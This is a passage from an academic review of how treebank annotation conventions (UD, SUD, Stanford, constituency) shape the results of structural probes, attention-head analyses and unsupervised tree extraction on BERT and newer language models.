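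Spanish and Portuguese grammar are too similar to explain why one language's trees are almost three times as deep as the other's. The Catalan and Spanish trees come from the AnCora project, whose annotators gave noun, adjective and adverb phrases many internal levels. The French annotators instead put determiners and adjectives side by side under the noun phrase. Among these five languages, two constituency treebanks can differ more from each other than constituency differs from UD.

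AnCora's trees are deep even for short sentences. The shortest tenth of the Catalan sentences average 9.5 words and 13.6 levels, while the longest tenth average 69.5 words and only 17.6 levels. In UD, average depth rises from 2.6 to 8.0 between the same two groups. A probe that detected little more than sentence length would therefore do well on Catalan depth in UD and badly on it in AnCora's format. This fits the single-property results, where Catalan and Spanish account for most of UD's advantage on depth. It can't fully explain the results for those languages, because the random model still did better on constituency in them over all four properties.

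Other single properties are just as unstable. For average clause length in Dutch, the constituency score was 0.21 higher on the whole treebank, but the UD score was 0.53 higher on the shortest sentences. Alzetta and colleagues also counted clauses differently in the two formats. UD doesn't mark clauses, so they counted its verbal and nominal predicates instead, and the average Vietnamese clause was 5.9 words long in UD and 13.6 in the constituency trees.

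Alzetta and colleagues conclude that BERT is sensitive to both formalisms and that the conditions for this sensitivity need more study. It seems safe to conclude only that BERT's vectors contain information that correlates with properties of both dependency and constituency trees. The differences between the scores reflect treebanks and sentence lengths as much as they reflect BERT. The article appeared in 2025, but BERT dates from 2018, and no one appears to have run the comparison on a model from 2025 or 2026.

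### A dependency probe on Minimalist trees

Minimalist trees have more layers than Penn-style ones, and no large treebank of them exists. Kennedy's method tests for them without a treebank. It applies a probe trained only on dependency trees to sentences in which two words are always one dependency link apart, but at varying distances in a Minimalist tree. If the probe's distances vary too, that variation can't have come directly from its training targets.

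Kennedy used Hewitt and Manning's own probe for layer 16 of BERT-large, and measured the distance between "what" and the last verb in 18,252 questions of five types. The Minimalist distances come from Kennedy's trees, and the last two columns follow from the published tables:

| Embedded clause | Example | Minimalist distance | Share kept | Difference from bare verb at 8 words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
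| Bare verb | What did you see him eat? | 11 | 21% | – |
| Infinitive | What did you want him to eat? | 13 | 32% | +0.02 |
| Finite | What did you think he ate? | 15 | 30% | +0.20 |
| Two infinitives | What did you expect her to want him to eat? | about 18 | 13% | +0.03 |
| Two finite clauses | What did you believe she suspected he ate? | about 22 | 14% | +0.21 |

The sentences fall into two groups. Questions with finite clauses have clearly longer distances, and those with infinitives are close to the bare-verb baseline. If the probe followed Minimalist distance, the last column would rise from row to row, and two infinitives would give a longer distance than one finite clause. The regression puts two infinitives well below one finite clause. At eight words, a second finite clause adds almost nothing to the distance.

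The regression includes the number of words between "what" and the verb. Each clause type has a main effect, which is its difference from the bare-verb baseline at zero words, and an interaction, which is how much that difference changes with each extra word. All four main effects are negative, and those for one infinitive (−0.169) and two finite clauses (−0.147) are statistically significant. Kennedy describes these two types as showing significantly longer distances than the baseline, but negative effects mean shorter distances.

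The interactions are positive, so longer sentences can reverse the order. For one infinitive, the interaction is 0.024 per word, and the difference becomes positive only after about seven words. In the simplest such question, with five words in between, the regression predicts a shorter distance than for a bare verb, which is the opposite of what Minimalist distance predicts. For one finite clause, the main effect is close to zero (−0.024) and the interaction is 0.028, so the distance is longer at every length in the data. (These figures assume plain word counts. If Kennedy had centred the counts on their average, the negative main effects would contradict the prediction at typical lengths.)

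A simpler explanation is that the probe responds to finiteness. "Ate" has tense and "eat" does not, and BERT could well store finite verbs differently without building any Minimalist structure. Kennedy replies that infinitives and bare verbs also differ, although neither is finite. But that contrast is the only one that changes direction at seven words, and it isn't well controlled. "To" takes up a word, so an infinitive question with the same word count as a bare-verb question must have a shorter subject or leave out some other word.

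Kennedy analysed only the 4,034 questions (22%) in which the probe's spanning tree linked "what" to the last verb, because distances from a wrong parse would be hard to interpret. But the spanning tree links words that are close together, so this filter tends to discard questions in which the measured distance is long. At eight words, it kept 42% of the infinitive questions but only 8% of the bare-verb ones. The low result for two infinitives may be partly due to keeping only the 13% with the shortest distances. If so, the filter removed some evidence for the Minimalist prediction. An analysis of all 18,252 questions would show the direction of the bias.

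The dependency trees aren't completely identical across conditions either. In Kennedy's parses, "him" depends on "see" or "expect", but "he" depends on "ate". The link between "what" and the last verb is the same in every tree, but the probe learned to fit all the distances in a sentence together, so a change nearby could affect the distance it predicts for that link.

This detail matters more for *Probing LLMs for Syntactic Structure Beyond Universal Dependencies*, which extended the approach to 13 newer models. Its probes placed the embedded subject and verb closer together in finite clauses and farther apart in infinitives, although they are one link apart in the parse it assumes. But on Kennedy's parse, "him" and "eat" are two links apart, while "he" and "ate" are one link apart. Dependency distance then predicts the finite result, and the extra word "to" could account for the infinitive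 result.

According to a footnote in the study, such a parse would increase the distance, but the design only needs the distance to be constant across conditions. It was constant in 98.8% of items when measured with an automatic parser, but that parser uses its own Stanford-style scheme, so the check doesn't establish what the probes learned from their UD treebank.

Kennedy's parse can't explain all of the newer study's results. It puts "what" and the embedded subject three links apart with a bare verb and two links apart in a finite clause, so the distance should shrink, but it grew in all 13 models. The study presents this as a replication of Kennedy's result, although Kennedy measured the distance to the verb. The pattern is at least similar. The finite clause stands out in every model, while the increase from bare verb to infinitive is small, and in three models it is close to zero or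 slightly negative.

In a control that used "expect" in both the finite and infinitive questions, the distance between subject and verb was still larger in the infinitive questions than in the finite ones for all 13 models. But in four models the finite distance was no longer shorter than the bare-verb distance, so part of the original reversal seems to depend on the choice of verbs.

Kennedy's better evidence against the finiteness explanation comes from a companion paper, *Evidence of Generative Syntax in Large Language Models* (2025), which compared 33,120 sentences such as "They seemed to annoy him" and "They wanted to annoy him". Both contain an infinitive, and their dependency trees are the same. In many Minimalist accounts, "want" takes a larger clause than "seem", so the subject should be farther from the words in that clause with "want". In probes on BERT, RoBERTa, GPT-2 and Qwen2.5,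 the subject was farther from the content words, but not consistently farther from "to".

Neither finiteness nor word order can explain that difference, but meaning could. In "They wanted to annoy him", "they" are the ones doing the wanting, while "seemed" describes the whole situation, so a model might represent "they" differently. The experiment used six verbs of each kind, so it can't easily separate clause size from verb meaning.

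### Rivals or two readings of the same vectors?

One model can support both dependency and constituency trees, because each probe uses its own combination of the numbers in the hidden states. These results therefore don't imply that a model represents only one kind.

The two kinds of tree also overlap, so it is hard to get separate evidence for each. For example, *Derivational Probing* (2025) reports that BERT builds small units such as subject noun phrases in its lower layers and joins them to the main verb in higher ones. Noun phrases are constituents, but the study measured everything with dependency links from an automatic parser, and counted a noun phrase as present when the probe had recovered the links inside it.

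The bracket counts from Arps and colleagues allow a rough test of whether the probe found more than a dependency tree contains. A probe that returned exactly the brackets in the Stanford dependency tree would find 54% of the constituency brackets, and 97% of the brackets it returned would be correct, for an F1 of about 69. The probe on RoBERTa reached 82.6, even though it also had to name the phrases. It must therefore have recovered phrases that are not units in the dependency tree, probably including many like "has slept in the garden".

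That is decent evidence that phrase information is available in RoBERTa's hidden states, but not that RoBERTa stores it separately from dependencies. A probe that can detect an auxiliary can learn that a verb phrase starts there, which is one of the rules a program would use to convert dependencies to phrases. Researchers could test for separate storage by giving a probe the dependency labels as well as the hidden states and measuring how much the hidden states add. They would have to do this with both UD and SUD labels, since SUD already contains more of the phrases.

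Even a clear result on that test would show only what a probe can extract. Agarwal, Jian and colleagues (*Mechanisms vs. Outcomes*, 2025) found that, across 32 openly available models, the syntactic features a probe could extract did not predict how well a model did on targeted tests of English syntax. A model whose vectors fit constituency trees unusually well might therefore be no better at the grammar those trees describe.

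## Which annotation conventions do attention heads appear to follow?

An attention weight connects two words, so researchers can compare attention with a tree without training a probe. Some of BERT's attention heads pick out single grammatical relations well, and one team tried to improve the match by changing three of UD's rules. But the new rules also made some links easier to guess from word order alone, so the higher scores are weak evidence that BERT's attention follows conventions different from UD's.

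### From weights to links

The simplest method takes one attention head and one word, and predicts a link to whichever other word receives the largest weight. Suppose an attention head assigns these weights for "garden" in "She has slept in the garden":

| She | has | slept | in | the |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.60 | 0.15 |

The predicted partner of "garden" is "in". If the researcher is looking for the syntactic head of "garden", "in" is right in SUD and wrong in UD, where the head is "slept". But UD also makes "garden" the head of "in", so a researcher who tests both directions would say that this attention head finds UD's "case" relation.

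Researchers usually calculate a separate accuracy for each relation and direction:

```
             links with this label where the first word
             gives its largest weight to the second
accuracy  =  ------------------------------------------
                    all links with this label
```

The first word is the dependent in one direction and the head in the other. Like the distance probe, a test of both directions can't determine whether "has" or "slept" is the head of the other, but it can help determine which of the two "She" attaches to.

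Researchers build a complete tree by treating attention weights as the strengths of possible links and finding the spanning tree with the greatest total weight. For single relations, the usual baseline links each word to the word at a fixed offset. For example, English determiners often come directly before their nouns, so always linking a determiner to the next word is right more than half the time.

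### Good at one relation, poor at whole sentences

Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues (2019), in *What Does BERT Look At?*, examined the 144 attention heads of BERT-base on Penn Treebank sentences annotated with Stanford Dependencies. Htut, Phang and colleagues (2019), in *Do Attention Heads in BERT Track Syntactic Dependencies?*, examined the 384 attention heads of BERT-large on an English UD treebank, ignoring the direction of links. The table gives the accuracy of the best attention head for each relation, with the fixed-offset baseline in brackets:

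| Linked words | Clark and colleagues (Stanford) | Htut and colleagues (UD) |
|---|---|---|
| Determiner and noun | 94.3 (51.7) | 96.3 (56.7) |
| Verb and object | 86.8 (40.0) | 86.4 (40.5) |
| Auxiliary and main verb | 81.1 (71.5) | 81.0 (55.5) |
| Adjective and noun | 75.6 (68.3) | 84.0 (78.7) |
| Subject and its head | 58.5 (45.5) | 60.7 (40.4) |
| Preposition and its noun ("in", "garden") | 76.3 (34.6) | 88.8 (38.7) |
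| Verb or noun and preposition ("slept", "in") | 66.7 (61.8) | no such link |
| Verb and noun after a preposition ("slept", "garden") | no such link | 32.1 (24.0) |

Htut and colleagues chose the best attention heads on the same sentences they used for scoring, which inflates the figures. The inflation can't be large, though, because a BERT with random weights, whose heads were chosen the same way, scored no higher than 22.2% on any relation.

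The last two rows show where the schemes disagree. Accuracy is higher for the Stanford link, but only 4.9 points above guessing by position. The UD link has a low accuracy, though its lead over its baseline is slightly larger, at 8.1 points. For UD's separate label for phrases that modify nouns, the best attention head reached 66.7% against a baseline of 35.4%, but that label may also include easy possessives such as "her garden". The models and texts also differ, so these figures aren't evidence for either scheme over the other.

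Clark and colleagues describe an attention head that tracks a grammatical relation but departs from the annotation. In a phrase like "the army's commander", the Stanford tree links "army" to "commander" as the possessor, but head 6 in layer 7 links the possessive marker "'s" to "commander". One would expect this link in a scheme that made "'s" the head of "the army's", as SUD does with prepositions. Clark and colleagues counted "'s" as correct, so the 80.5% they report for possessives measures agreement with a slightly relaxed version of the Stanford scheme. They take such disagreements as a sign that BERT's syntactic behaviour is a by-product of its training rather than a copy of a human design.

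No single attention head did well on whole sentences. The best one in BERT-base found the correct syntactic head for 34.5% of words, compared with 26.3% for always choosing the next word. Htut and colleagues built spanning trees and gave the algorithm the correct root, but the trees were still not much better than a left-to-right chain.

Combining attention heads works much better. Clark and colleagues trained a classifier to weight all 144 heads according to the two words involved, and it reached a UAS of 77. The same classifier reached 30 when BERT's weights were random. But the classifier learned its weighting from gold trees, so the result depends on the annotation scheme, as it would for a probe on hidden states.

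### Changing UD to fit BERT

Limisiewicz, Rosa and Mareček (2020), in *Universal Dependencies According to BERT*, noticed that attention in BERT systematically departed from UD, and changed the annotation to match:

| Construction | UD | Modified rule |
|---|---|---|
| "Cat is an animal" | "animal" is the root | "is" is the root, and "cat" attaches to it |
| "There is a spoon" | "there" is not the subject | "there" is the subject |
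| "Apples, oranges and pears" | "pears" attaches to "apples" | "pears" attaches to "oranges" |

The new rules for copulas and coordination resemble SUD's. Limisiewicz and colleagues did not adopt all of SUD because they saw that it, too, differed systematically from BERT's attention. Their rules treat prepositions and ordinary auxiliaries as UD does, so the tree for "She has slept in the garden" does not change.

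They also found that several attention heads may share one relation. For example, one head in layer 3 links an adjective to its noun when the words are at most two positions apart, and another in layer 7 does so over longer distances. They therefore averaged the weights of up to four heads per relation and direction. Their procedure starts with the most accurate head and adds another whenever this improves the average's accuracy. Once there are four, another head can replace one of them.

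For English, attention heads were selected on 1,000 automatically parsed sentences from European Parliament debates and scored on a separate Universal Dependencies (UD) treebank. Heads selected on only ten sentences beat the positional baseline on relations that don't involve whole clauses.

These are the scores for English with up to four attention heads:

| Relation (direction) | Accuracy, original UD | Accuracy, modified UD | Baseline, original | Baseline, modified |
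|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subject (from head) | 70.1 | 76.0 | 24.6 | 45.8 |
| Auxiliary (from head) | 83.1 | 88.0 | 65.2 | 69.2 |
| Coordinated word (from head) | 47.1 | 51.3 | 27.8 | 31.7 |
| Object (to head) | 90.8 | 89.3 | 39.2 | 39.2 |
| Clause as subject (to head) | 58.6 | 24.1 | 23.3 | 20.0 |
| Average, non-clausal relations | 73.4 | 74.1 | 49.1 | 52.8 |
| Average, clausal relations | 41.0 | 38.3 | 24.7 | 20.5 |

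Limisiewicz and colleagues emphasise the gain of 5.9 points for subjects, but the baseline rose by 21.2 points, so the lead over it fell from 45.5 to 30.2 points. The baseline rose because of sentences like "Cat is an animal", where the subject is next to "is" but three words away from "animal".

The original baseline of 24.6 may be too low, since Htut and colleagues report 40.4 for subjects on an English treebank from the same UD collection. With their figure, the lead over the baseline would barely have changed (29.7 before and 30.2 after). Either way, the higher accuracy gives little reason to think the new rule captures something about BERT beyond a preference for nearby words. The two accuracies also come from different tests, because the relation covers different word pairs now that "there" counts as a subject.

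The large drop for clauses as subjects is less serious than it looks because the relation is very rare. The percentages match 17 and then 7 correct answers out of 29. Averaged over all clausal relations, the lead over the baseline grew slightly, from 16.3 to 17.8 points, while for non-clausal relations it shrank from 24.3 to 21.3.

With the modified annotation, combining four attention heads instead of using one raised the accuracy for subjects from 62.7% to 76.0%, more than twice the gain from changing the annotation rules. The complete trees that Limisiewicz and colleagues built from 48 heads reached a UAS of 52.0, against 35.5 for a right-branching baseline. They scored these trees on unmodified UD to make them comparable with earlier work, so this score doesn't show that the new rules help.

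The paper also covers multilingual BERT in nine languages, but compares the two versions of UD only for English. The trees were worse than simple branching baselines in Korean (28.8 against 49.3) and Turkish (29.3 against 38.8). Calling the modified rules "BERT's syntax" in general would be premature.

### Is fitting the scheme to the model circular?

If researchers change the gold trees to resemble a model's attention, the two will tend to agree more, but the trees may no longer provide an outside standard.

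The changes that Limisiewicz and colleagues made have some merit. They changed only three rules, and linguists had already argued for treating copulas and coordination this way in SUD. Some scores fell, so the team didn't keep adjusting the scheme until every score improved. They also selected the attention heads on different sentences from the ones they used for scoring, so the accuracies are unlikely to reflect quirks of a few sentences.

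That split protects the choice of attention heads, but not necessarily the choice of rules. Limisiewicz and colleagues say they based the rules on initial experiments and on looking at attention weights, but they don't say which sentences they looked at or which other changes they considered. A cleaner design would use one set of sentences to propose rules, a second to select attention heads and a third to compute scores.

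Testing on held-out data would not be enough, because a bad scheme can also do well there. For example, a scheme in which every word depends on the next word would fit new sentences very well, since Clark and colleagues found five attention heads in BERT that put more than half their weight on the next word. But that scheme would not describe grammar. Researchers therefore need to check whether a new rule increases the lead over a positional baseline, and the rule for subjects hardly does, if at all.

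Held-out constructions would be a more informative test than held-out sentences. If heads link subjects to "is" because it is the finite verb, they should also link "She" to "has" in "She has slept", even though the modified scheme keeps UD's link to "slept". If they link subjects to "is" only because it is close, that link should be weaker in "The cat, according to my neighbour, is an animal". Researchers could also choose the rules using BERT and then test them on a different model.

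Comparing two existing schemes avoids part of the problem, since neither was designed to fit BERT. Jian and Reddy compared UD with SUD and found that trees from BERT's attention matched SUD better. This fits the changes to copulas and coordination, but SUD's links are also shorter on average, so the result may partly reflect the same preference for nearby words.

### Phrases from the same kind of weights

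Mareček and Rosa (2019), in *From Balustrades to Pierre Vinken*, used attention weights to build constituency trees from translation models for English, French and German. In many attention heads, they saw runs of neighbouring words that all had their largest attention weight on the same word. They treated each run as a possible phrase, added up the evidence from all 96 heads, and used an algorithm to choose the best binary tree. The procedure involved no training or selection of heads.

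The extracted trees scored better than the best baseline in every language, with F1 of about 33 in English (baseline 26.8), 43 to 44 in German (34.8) and 42 to 44 in French (31.3). Mareček and Rosa attribute the low English scores mainly to annotation style. The extracted trees looked similar in all three languages, but the English gold trees branch strongly to the right, while the German and French ones are flatter.

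Their scoring rule counts a predicted phrase as correct if it doesn't cross the boundary of any gold phrase. Suppose the method groups "She has" in "She has slept in the garden". The Penn-style tree contains the phrase "has slept in the garden", which "She has" crosses, so the prediction counts as wrong. A flat tree, [She has slept [in the garden]], has no such phrase, so the same prediction counts as correct. Flat gold trees therefore raise all scores, including the baselines', though this doesn't explain why the lead over the baseline is also larger in German and French.

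Mareček and Rosa then used only the attention heads that gave the best trees, which raised F1 by 3 to 10 points. They were reluctant to draw strong conclusions, partly because they had probably overfit the selection to their data. They also warned in a footnote that choosing heads was "contaminating" a linguistically uninformed method with their own idea of a good phrase. This is the reverse of the earlier circularity problem, because here the researchers chose the heads to fit the annotation scheme.

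Kim, Choi and colleagues (2020), in *Are Pre-trained Language Models Aware of Phrases?*, assumed that two neighbouring words belong to the same phrase if their attention weights are spread over the sentence in a similar way, so they split each sentence first where the weights of neighbouring words differed most. They tested two sizes each of BERT, GPT-2, RoBERTa and XLNet on the Penn Treebank, and used gold trees only to choose the best layer, attention head and distance measure for each model.

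Only one of the eight models, XLNet-base, beat a tree that always branches to the right. It reached an F1 of 40.1, against 39.4 for the right-branching tree and about 20 for an XLNet with random weights. The right-branching tree is a strong baseline because it closely matches Penn conventions. For "She has slept in the garden", it is identical to the Penn-style tree.

The models found more noun phrases than this baseline (38% to 56%, against 24%) but far fewer verb phrases (21% to 33%, against 71%). When Kim and colleagues added a preference for right-branching trees, F1 rose to between 41.3 and 48.3, mostly because the method recovered more verb phrases and subordinate clauses. They conclude that the models don't properly capture the right-branching nature of English, at least by this measure.

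A simpler reading is that this kind of attention pattern groups short phrases but not the long, nested verb phrases of the Penn Treebank. Under a flatter scheme, missing those phrases would not count as an error. The model may still encode them, since a probe that Arps and colleagues trained on RoBERTa's hidden states recovered much more of the Penn structure.

Even the share of attention heads counted as "syntactic" depends on the method. *Syntax Representation in Word Embeddings and Neural Networks* (Limisiewicz and Mareček, 2020) lists the shares found in different studies: 46% in the study with modified UD, 19% to 33% in Mareček and Rosa's work on phrases, and 15% to 19% in a study of dependencies in translation models. The studies also examined different models, but they can't all have measured the same thing.

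### What a large weight does not show

An attention head can put a large weight on a word without much effect on the model's output. Mareček and Rosa point out that the vector at a word's position usually already contains information about other words, and that later steps in the same layer can mix or ignore what a head contributes. In layers 6 to 10 of BERT, more than half of the attention goes to a marker that separates texts. Clark and colleagues found that changing this attention hardly affects the output. They leave the marker out when they score heads, so the word they count as most attended may have received only a small part of the total weight.

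Clark and colleagues acknowledge evidence that attention weights can often change substantially without changing a prediction. They reply that they want to know what the model has learned, and that finding an attention head that tracks a relation is important even if the model doesn't always use it. That is a reasonable defence of their own claims, but it doesn't support the stronger claim that BERT processes sentences by following Stanford or UD links.

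Timkey and Linzen (2026), in *Do Syntax Heads Influence Model Behavior?*, tested the stronger claim on GPT-2 small, a causal model from 2019. Earlier work had found four attention heads that link verbs to their subjects. In sentences such as "The flower by the bed is …", Timkey and Linzen forced all four heads to attend only to the wrong noun, "bed", and checked whether the model gave "made" a higher probability than "blooming" as the next word. On their scale, 1 means the model behaves as if the true subject were the only noun, and 0 means it behaves as if the wrong noun were.

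The average fell from 0.94 to 0.72, so the model still mostly treated "flower" as the subject. The effect was not significantly larger than that of redirecting four random attention heads on this measure, but it was on a second measure based on the probabilities of all possible next words. The experiment used only 48 sentences, but it shows that an attention head with a clear syntactic pattern may not be essential for the corresponding prediction.

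Attention heads of this kind may matter more during training. *Sudden Drops in the Loss* (2023) reports that attention to syntactic neighbours appears abruptly in BERT, shortly before the model improves on grammatical tests, and that suppressing it for too long does lasting damage. In *Language Models Grow Less Humanlike beyond Phase Transition*, Aoyama and Wilcox (2025) found a similar sequence in causal models (Pythia and small GPT-2 models they trained themselves). Timkey and Linzen suggest that the patterns in the finished GPT-2 could be left over from such a stage.

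Studies from 2026 have found attention heads with clearer effects in larger causal models, but did not define these heads by treebank links. In *Separating Syntax from Language* (2026), a single head in Llama 3 8B strongly influenced which syntactic structure the model used when translating, while in mGPT the effect was more spread out. *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models* (2026) reports that amplifying three heads in Pythia 1B improved or maintained accuracy on sentences with a displaced phrase, such as questions with "what". These heads also seemed to help with other kinds of hierarchical structure, so no single relation label would describe them well.

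Attention is also only part of the mechanism. *On the Emergence and Test-Time Use of Structural Information* (2026) switched off components one at a time while models performed syntactic transformations. The feed-forward blocks, which process each word's vector separately, accounted for 65% of the total effect and attention for 35%.

The study closest to the dispute about function words is *Function Words as Statistical Cues for Language Learning* by Yang, Getz and Wilcox (2026). They trained small GPT-2 models on English and found that a few attention heads, mainly in layers 3 and 4, accounted for most of the attention to function words. Blocking attention to and from function words lowered accuracy on grammatical tests, but less than deleting the words did. The models evidently rely on function words, but a model could rely on "has" whether it is the head of "slept", as in SUD, or a marker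 attached to "slept", as in UD. The result therefore fits both conventions.

No one appears to have compared UD with SUD, or tested the three modified rules, on the attention heads of a model from 2025 or 2026. Such a test would have to account for word order, because a causal model can only attend to earlier words. In "The flower by the bed is blooming", "blooming" is not yet available when the model processes "is", so a head that attends from verbs to their subjects can link "flower" only to "is". SUD contains that link and UD does not, but the match would reflect word order. A fairer comparison would use the attention weights at "blooming", where both "flower" and "is" are available.

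## What structure appears when no treebank is used to find it?

Researchers can derive trees from a language model without using gold trees to train a probe or select attention heads. Trees derived from BERT-era models match treebanks about as well as a chain that links neighbouring words, or up to 12 points better with the most successful method. The annotation scheme still affects these results, because researchers score the derived trees against gold trees.

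### Masking one word, then another

Wu, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Perturbed Masking*, made use of the fact that BERT can fill in blanks. To measure how much "slept" affects "garden" in "She has slept in the garden", their method works like this:

1. Replace "garden" with a blank and record BERT's vector at that position.
2. Replace "slept" with a blank as well, and record the vector at the position of "garden" again.
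3. Calculate the distance between the two vectors.

A large distance means that "slept" strongly influenced what BERT predicted in place of "garden". Repeating the steps for every pair of words gives a table of influences, and a standard algorithm then finds the tree with the greatest total influence. Nothing in the procedure learns from a treebank, although Wu and colleagues gave both the algorithm and the baselines the correct root of each sentence.

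These are the UAS results on two sets of English sentences with UD trees:

| Method | Short newspaper sentences | 1,000 sentences of mixed length |
|---|---|---|
| Masking, distance between vectors | 58.6 | 41.7 |
| Masking, change in the word's probability | 52.7 | 34.1 |
| Every word depends on the next word | 49.5 | 35.0 |
| Masking, BERT with random weights | 16.9 | 10.2 |

BERT's training clearly matters, but the best version beats the chain by only 6.7 points on the longer sentences. Ignoring direction widens the lead to 12.2 points (52.1 against 39.9). Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the method mostly recovers simple, local links.

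They also examined the disagreements and found some of the derived links defensible. In "It closed on Sunday", for example, the method made "on" the head of "Sunday", while the gold tree has the reverse. They concluded that BERT has learned "its own syntax" rather than copying a human design. But SUD also makes "on" the head, so this example only shows a departure from UD. Scoring the same trees against SUD would show how many of the other disagreements disappear. Jian and Reddy's attention-based trees matched SUD better than UD.

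Wu and colleagues used the same influences to build constituency trees, by repeatedly splitting the sentence into parts whose words have little effect on each other. These trees had an F1 of 42.1 on the Penn Treebank, against 39.8 for trees that always branch to the right. Like Kim and colleagues' attention-based trees, they included more of the noun phrases than the right-branching trees did (45% against 25%) but fewer of the verb phrases (47% against 72%).

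### Are the derived trees useful?

A tree that disagrees with linguists might still be useful in practice. Wu and colleagues tested this on a task in which a program classifies the opinion about one aspect of a product or restaurant. In "I hated their fajitas, but their salads were great", the opinion is negative for "fajitas" and positive for "salads". Their classifier gives more weight to words that are close to the aspect in a tree, so they could swap one kind of tree for another:

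| Source of the distances | Laptops, accuracy | Restaurants, accuracy | Restaurants, F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trees from a trained parser | 76.1 | 81.0 | 72.3 |
| Trees from BERT | 76.0 | 81.2 | 73.0 |
| Positions in the sentence | 75.2 | 81.1 | 71.8 |
| Chain of neighbouring words | 74.4 | 80.8 | 72.7 |

BERT's trees did as well as the parser's, but the task barely distinguishes good trees from bad ones. On the restaurant data, all four accuracies are within 0.4 points of each other, and the chain has a higher F1 than the parser. These results therefore don't show that BERT's trees describe English syntax as well as the parser's do.

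### Linking words that predict each other

Hoover, Sordoni and colleagues (2021), in *Linguistic Dependencies and Statistical Dependence*, masked the same pairs of words to test a more specific hypothesis, that words linked by grammar are also the words that best predict each other. Their measure compares two probabilities:

```
                       p(garden | all the other words)
score  =  log  ---------------------------------------------
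                p(garden | all the other words except slept)
```

If BERT gives "garden" a probability of 8% when "slept" is visible and 2% when it is hidden, the ratio is 4 and the score is 2 bits. A rarer word whose probability fell from 0.08% to 0.02% would get the same score. Wu and colleagues' probability version uses the difference between the two probabilities instead, so it would give the rarer word almost no weight.

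Hoover and colleagues added the scores for the two directions and took the tree with the highest total. They compared the results with Stanford Dependencies on 1,700 newspaper sentences. The table shows the percentage of gold links that each method recovered:

| Source of the tree | All links | Links between neighbours | Longer links |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of neighbouring words | 49 | 100 | 0 |
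| DistilBERT (a smaller BERT) | 48 | 72 | 24 |
| BERT-large | 47 | 81 | 13 |
| XLNet-base | 45 | 66 | 25 |
| Word2Vec (one fixed vector per word) | 39 | 59 | 19 |
| Random tree | 22 | 34 | 10 |

No model beat the chain baseline, which simply links neighbouring words. BERT-large came close mainly because it also links neighbours, and it was hardly better than a random tree on longer links. XLNet did better on longer links, possibly because it learned to predict words in many different orders.

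To test whether word meanings were obscuring the grammar and lowering the scores, Hoover and colleagues repeated the calculation with the probabilities of parts of speech instead of words, but the best score was still 48%. A model trained partly to reconstruct syntax trees reached 45%, against 44% for an ordinary model of a similar type. Scores were also no higher on sentences whose words the models predicted well. They conclude that statistical dependence, as these models estimate it, is a poor guide to linguistic dependency.

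The trees from different models shared only 25% to 48% of their links. This low overlap is evidence against the idea that such methods reveal a model's natural syntax, unless models with similar abilities have very different syntaxes.

The baseline depends on the scheme here too. In the running sentence, linking neighbouring words recovers three of the five links in a basic Stanford tree, but two in UD. On UD treebanks, the trees from multilingual BERT scored higher than this baseline in German (46% against 42%) but lower in Korean (49% against 58%) and Turkish (48% against 55%). Comparing scores between languages is a further problem, since Nivre and Fang argue in *Universal Dependency Evaluation* that attachment scores favour languages that express grammar through separate words rather than word endings.

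These scores are far below the roughly 80% that structural probes reach, but the two results are compatible. A probe learns to fit the treebank, while the masking methods measure only how words affect BERT's predictions, which also depend on meaning and common phrases. Wu and colleagues describe their result as a lower bound on the syntax that can be found without supervision.

### How disputed heads distort the score

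Researchers had faced the same evaluation problem before BERT, with parsers that learn a grammar without gold trees. Schwartz, Abend and colleagues (2011), in *Neutralizing Linguistically Problematic Annotations in Unsupervised Dependency Parsing Evaluation*, took three such parsers and changed at most 18 of their several thousand parameters. The changes reversed links to match the gold trees in constructions where linguists disagree about which word is the head, such as "to eat", "can eat", "John Doe" and "in the house". Attachment scores rose by 9.3 to 15.1 points. About 43% of the words in the training corpus belong to at least one of these constructions.

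Because ignoring direction solves only part of the problem, Schwartz and colleagues proposed a measure called Neutral Edge Direction (NED). It accepts a predicted head if that word is the gold head, a gold dependent, or the head of the gold head. Their example is "I want to eat", where the parser makes "to" the head of "eat" and the gold tree does the reverse:

| Word | Gold head | Predicted head | UAS | Undirected | NED |
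|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | want | want | correct | correct | correct |
| want | root | root | correct | correct | correct |
| to | eat | want | wrong | wrong | correct |
| eat | want | to | wrong | correct | correct |

The score rises from two of four words to three, then to four. Under NED, "want" counts as a correct head of "to" because it is the head of "eat", the gold head of "to".

Schwartz and colleagues also scored two dependency conversions of the same Penn Treebank sentences against each other. The conversions agreed on 85.6% of heads by the usual measure, 90.3% ignoring direction and 95.3% under NED. When the SUD tree of "She has slept in the garden" is scored against the UD tree, counting the root as a possible head, one of the six words is correct by the usual measure and all but "She" are correct under NED.

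NED counts some errors as correct, such as treating "big" as the head of "house" in "big house", and still counts some legitimate analyses of "John and Mary" as errors. Schwartz and colleagues therefore recommend reporting NED alongside the attachment score.

When Wu and colleagues scored their trees with NED, the lead over the chain grew to 28.4 points (69.6 against 41.2). They took this as a sign that BERT captures links between words without following one particular scheme. But they reported NED only for a chain in which every word depends on the next one. A chain in which every word depends on the previous one has a very low UAS on UD trees, but it gains more from NED. In the running sentence, it makes "slept" the head of "in" and "the" the head of "garden", and both links count as correct under NED. Leaving aside the root, its score rises from zero words to two, while the other chain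 stays at two. BERT's lead might therefore be smaller against the better of the two chains.

### Scoring only what the schemes share

NED covers only short chains of links and ignores relation labels. Tsarfaty, Nivre and Andersson, in *Evaluating Dependency Parsing*, proposed a more general way to compare parsers trained on different schemes:

1. Convert each dependency tree into nested groups, where a group is a word together with everything below it.
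2. Build a shared gold tree from the groups that appear in every scheme's gold tree.
3. Count the changes needed to turn the parser's groups into the shared tree, leaving out any that the parser's own gold tree would also need.

"On Sunday" is one group whichever word is its head. For "would have worked", one scheme groups "have worked" and another groups "would have". These groups conflict, so the shared tree has neither. In the running sentence, UD has two groups, "in the garden" and the whole sentence. SUD has these plus "the garden" and "slept in the garden". The shared tree is therefore the same as UD's, but a parser trained on SUD is not penalized for finding the two extra groups.

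Tsarfaty and colleagues tested the method on different dependency conversions of the Penn Treebank. One of their parsers had a UAS of 89.7 when trained and scored on trees with function words as heads, and 88.2 with content words as heads. Each version scored only about 61 on the other scheme's trees. On the shared trees, they scored 94.9 and 95.0, a difference that was not significant.

The change of measure explains most of this convergence. When Tsarfaty and colleagues counted changes to groups but kept each scheme's own gold trees, the scores were already 94.7 and 95.0. The shared trees removed only part of the small remaining gap. In another comparison, one conversion was 1.9 points ahead on UAS but 0.4 points behind on the shared trees, and the 0.4-point difference was significant.

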